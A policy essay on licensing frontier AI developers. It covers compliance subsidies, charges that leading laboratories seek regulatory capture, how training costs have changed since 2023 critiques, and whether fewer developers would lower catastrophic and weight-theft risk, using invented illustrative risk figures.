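A subsidy can keep a company in business that will never support itself. Under the formula, a developer that starts with MiniMax's $141 million and doubles its budget every year would need about $29 million in subsidies over two years and nothing after that. It would need about $84 million over seven years if its budget grew by 20% a year, and $18 million every year if its budget never grew. Anthropic would have needed about $3 million in 2023 and nothing since. A three-year limit would cover developers that grow as Anthropic did and cap the loss on the others, but it would also cut off some that were growing slowly.

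The FDA's eligibility tests for small-business fee relief would work badly in AI. Safe Superintelligence, with billions of dollars and no sales, would have qualified under a revenue limit, and many of the best-funded challengers would qualify under a 500-employee limit. Research spending is a better measure of need. Congress would also be very unlikely to subsidise Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai, though they are useful examples of size. The FDA's draft agreement with device makers would similarly limit small-business waivers to American firms, according to MedTech Dive.

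A subsidy that ends abruptly gives firms more reason to stay small than one that shrinks gradually. If the state paid the full $25 million to every developer with a training budget below $200 million, a developer that crossed the line would lose a sum equal to an eighth of that budget at once. Under F − tB, it would lose only five cents for each extra dollar it spent on training, which is unlikely to hold back a company that expects to grow. The disadvantage is that payments would continue, in shrinking amounts, up to a training budget of $500 million. The FDA's drug waiver avoids rewarding firms for staying small by covering only a company's first application, so staying under 500 employees afterwards brings no further waiver.

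The most serious objection is that the state would be paying for more companies to build a dangerous technology. Suppose each licensed developer had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. If subsidies increased the number of developers from five to fifteen, the total risk would rise from about 0.5% to 1.5% a year. But if the other ten would otherwise operate under an exemption, with a 0.3% chance each, the total risk without subsidies would be about 3.4%, and paying for their compliance would cut it by more than half. The percentages are invented, but they show why a subsidy is easier to defend for developers that would exist anyway than for those it would bring into the market. Providing security engineers and testers instead of cash would ensure that the subsidy went to safety work, although it would still free some of the developer's own budget for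 chips.

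## Who gains if a licence keeps rivals out, and is safety better or worse for it?

Critics of AI licensing often merge the claim that the leading laboratories want a licence in order to exclude their rivals with the claim that a licence would exclude those rivals whatever anyone wanted. Either can be true without the other. Mullin (2025), in *California’s A.B. 412*, warned that a bill making developers disclose every registered copyrighted work in their training data could crush start-ups and cement a monopoly for large technology companies. The bill was meant to help artists and writers, not AI companies. Conversely, a laboratory could lobby for a licence to hurt its rivals and find that the compliance cost was too small to stop them.

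The best evidence of a laboratory's motive for supporting licensing would be internal documents comparing its own compliance costs with its rivals'. Without them, one can look at whether it asks for duties that burden small firms without improving safety, and whether it asks for the same things in private as in public. Whatever the motive, whether licensing keeps smaller developers out can be judged from compliance costs relative to their budgets, how long they wait for approval, and how many enter the market before and after the rule.

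### The charge of regulatory capture in 2026

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks used the phrase for Amodei's November plan. He repeated that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, and argued that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. This is mainly a claim about the plan's effect, and it depends on where the threshold is set. Anthropic's June framework would exempt almost all the companies that build such models.

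Sacks would rather rely on lawsuits. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wanted to, without an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and without an approval process that replaced product liability. But liability, unlike a licence, favours small developers. A developer with $50 million in assets can lose at most $50 million, even if its model does $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it deters Google. Compulsory insurance would help correct that, but the premium would be another cost of entry.

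Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, also calls the leading laboratories a cartel in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (Cohere, 2026). His main precedent is the SEC's decision in 1975 to recognise three credit rating agencies without publishing criteria for others. The SEC recognised a few more over the next 25 years, but mergers brought the number back down to three. Congress created a formal registration process in 2006, yet the same three firms still issue well over 90% of ratings. The example concerns evaluators rather than developers, and it is a good reason to publish the criteria for licensing AI evaluators from the start. Gomez says AI needs guardrails, but he competes with the companies he criticises and is no more disinterested than Amodei.

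An agreement among the leading developers to slow down would help those outside it by giving them a chance to catch up. It would protect the leaders only if a licence or some other barrier also held the others back, so an agreement combined with such a barrier deserves more suspicion than either alone.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei is sincere, but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make other companies adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. He also doubts that evaluators embedded at Anthropic would stay independent. If they have the same skills as its staff and earn a fifth as much, he expects them to apply for jobs there. Such capture would weaken the rule without lowering compliance costs for newcomers.

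When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, safety advocates complained that it was too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a federal court a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Evaluators would have had to register but not to meet any standard, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) called the bill "remarkably self-serving". That may be true, but small developers could easily afford cheap, undemanding audits, and a company trying to exclude them would more likely have asked for expensive ones.

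Other evidence about Anthropic's motives is mixed. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic was the only one of the biggest AI companies not to sign a letter by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, supporting open-weight models. Anthropic would gain commercially from having fewer open rivals, but a company worried about misuse would also have refused to sign. On the other side, Amodei was already calling for regulation in Senate testimony in July 2023, when Anthropic was a challenger and a licence would have taken a noticeable part of its budget. The public evidence makes it much easier to believe that Anthropic wants rules it can accept than that it wants to shut out small rivals.

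The other laboratories are harder to judge. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds varied proposals without clear rules. The effect on rivals depends on details these proposals leave out.

### What has changed since 2023

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that a licence would concentrate the industry without containing dangerous models. Malicious developers would ignore it, so the government would have to monitor data centres. Because a model of any given ability gets cheaper to train every year, the monitoring would have to cover smaller and smaller projects until there were too many to police. They thought a licence would delay dangerous models by a few years at most, and that in the meantime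 only a handful of companies could build the best models.

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was more concerned about power. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will do no harm, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be misused. A regulator that insists on safety would therefore let the public use powerful models only through a restricted service, while the developers kept full access. The developers could then extend their lead by studying and modifying the models and using them to build better ones. The board that decided who could join them might become the most powerful group in the world.

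The cost figures in both pieces are old. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days. At the rental prices they quote, those roughly 553,000 chip-hours would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the bottom of the range. They also say that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. The OpenAI analysis behind this figure measured computing power rather than money, and chips also improved over the period, so the cost probably fell by more.

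At the rates given earlier for better training methods and cheaper computing, the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls by about three quarters a year. A model as capable as GPT-4, which Howard thought might have cost around $100 million, would cost about $1 million to train today. That estimate extrapolates from an older trend, but DeepSeek-V3, which outperformed the original GPT-4, cost only $5.6 million for its final training run in 2024. The enforcement problem Kapoor and Narayanan describe has therefore become worse for any fixed level of capability.

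But staying at the frontier has become far more expensive. Howard thought any large company could join the leaders by spending about $100 million. The most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, and Anthropic spends about $20 billion a year on research computing. Only a handful of companies can build the best models because of these costs, not because of licensing.

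Some of what Howard feared has also happened without a licence, because insiders already have access to models that the public doesn't. In June 2026 only about 20 government-approved customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol. VandeHei and Allen report that by November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release.

However, laboratories now use their models extensively before release, which weakens one of Howard's premises. He wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. In November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a development licence partly because of this kind of internal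 use.

### Can the sponsors' bias be set aside?

Supporters of licensing reply that proposals such as Anthropic's June framework cover only the largest companies, so the sponsors carry the burden themselves. That is true of the framework, but the direct burden is light. The middle conditions would cost $27 million a year, about 0.14% of Anthropic's research computing budget. The power to block a release is a more serious burden, since a three-month delay might cost Anthropic $1.2 billion. A company that only wanted to hurt smaller rivals would have little reason to suggest that power. The reply is weaker for the leaked bill, which made the power much harder to use.

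Another reply is that a company able to pay for frontier training can also pay for compliance, as Buhl and colleagues argue about safety cases. At $2 per H100 hour, the $27 million is about 2% of the cost of a 10^27 FLOP run, 19% of a 10^26 run and nearly twice the cost of a 10^25 run. The argument therefore holds for today's frontier, but not for a licence that imposed the middle conditions on everyone above 10^25 FLOP.

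A sponsor's bias does not make a rule wrong, as the midwifery laws that doctors backed showed. Amodei concedes that regulation is often "both ineffective and burdensome" and wants safeguards against political favouritism in any power to block models. Bias is a reason to check the details that a sponsor could tilt in its favour, such as the threshold and the choice of evaluators, and to have someone else draft them. Many critics of the laboratories would accept this. Karpf wants the government to enforce the rules, and Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, favours regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

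### Would fewer developers be safer?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make AI's risks more acute, and Karpf agrees. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill in deciding who wins. But a laboratory races mainly against whoever is close behind it. A fixed cost of $27 million might remove developers of MiniMax's size, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be as close to one another as before.

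Fewer developers would be easier to monitor. Khan suggests that the government itself test frontier models, a plan that relies on there being only about five laboratories. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise warn about having too many developers to police. But excluded developers don't always stop work. If they move abroad or train models just below the threshold, the regulator has fewer companies to inspect but knows less about the ones it no longer oversees.

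Fewer laboratories would also mean fewer places to steal weights from, which bears on Anderljung and colleagues' concern about the spread of dangerous models. If six laboratories each have a 5% chance of a theft every year, the chance of at least one theft is 26%. With three laboratories it is 14%. Howard's argument implies that the remaining laboratories would attract more thieves, because outsiders would have no other way to get full access to a powerful model. If that doubled the chance at each of the three, the chance of at least one theft would rise to 27%. The benefit is also smaller if the excluded developers have older models, which are less worth stealing.

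Howard expects concentration to raise prices and reduce innovation. In the Cournot model, going from five equal firms to three raises the margin on each unit by half. Removing several small developers that together hold a few percent of the market would affect prices much less, at least until one of them would have grown into a larger competitor.

The loss to safety research could be more serious. Howard, like Kapoor and Narayanan, thinks a wide range of outsiders will find problems that a few companies miss. Outsiders can study an open-weight model far more closely than one they reach through a chat service. New developers can also change how the others behave. Amodei says Anthropic set out to reduce overall AI risk by showing responsible practices were possible, so that other companies would copy them to compete for staff. If he is right, a licence that had kept Anthropic out in 2021 would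 have made AI more dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about political power. A few companies would decide what chatbots may say to most of the public, and in policy debates they could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

Errors would spread more widely too. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects a good job applicant 20% of the time. If five employers use five unrelated tools, the chance that all five reject her is about 0.03%. If they all use the same tool, and it makes the same decision each time, the chance is 20%. Security flaws spread similarly when thousands of applications rely on one model. A licence with a high threshold would do less damage here than Kapoor and Narayanan feared, because an employer doesn't need a frontier model to sort job applications and could choose among many models that need no licence.

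### Keeping out the unsafe or the poor

The effect on safety depends on why a developer stays out. Suppose ten developers want to train large models. Five are careful, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and five are careless, each with a 0.5% chance. Two of the careful developers and three of the careless ones can afford a large fixed cost. The table shows the total of these invented risks under four rules.

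| Rule | Who remains | Total risk a year | Average per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 5 careful, 5 careless | 3.0% | 0.30% |
| Expensive paperwork that reveals nothing about safety | 2 careful, 3 careless | 1.7% | 0.34% |
| Cheap test that careless developers fail | 5 careful | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| The same test at a high price | 2 careful | 0.2% | 0.10% |

The paperwork and the cheap test each leave five developers, but total risk is more than three times as high with the paperwork. The paperwork lowers total risk only by reducing the number of developers, and those that remain are slightly more dangerous on average.

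The expensive test gives the lowest risk, so excluding careful but poor developers does improve safety somewhat. If all five careful developers stayed, each one's risk would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.04% to match it. Three small laboratories are unlikely to improve the whole industry that much through their research and example. The case for admitting them therefore rests partly on lower prices and less concentrated power, and people who take the risk of catastrophe seriously may reasonably think these benefits don't justify an extra 0.3 percentage points of risk a year.

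Real licence conditions differ in how well they separate careless developers from those that are short of money. A laboratory that can't afford two long risk reports a year may still be safe. A test for dangerous biological abilities measures what the model can do, whoever owns it. Security is harder to classify, because a laboratory that can't afford to protect a dangerous model is unsafe even if it is careful. Security makes up $15 million of the $27 million, so a large part of the cost that would exclude smaller developers also pays for real protection. If a laboratory can't afford to secure a dangerous model, the state could reasonably either refuse the licence or help to pay for the security. It has much less reason to turn away a laboratory whose model passed the tests but whose staff could not keep up with the reports.
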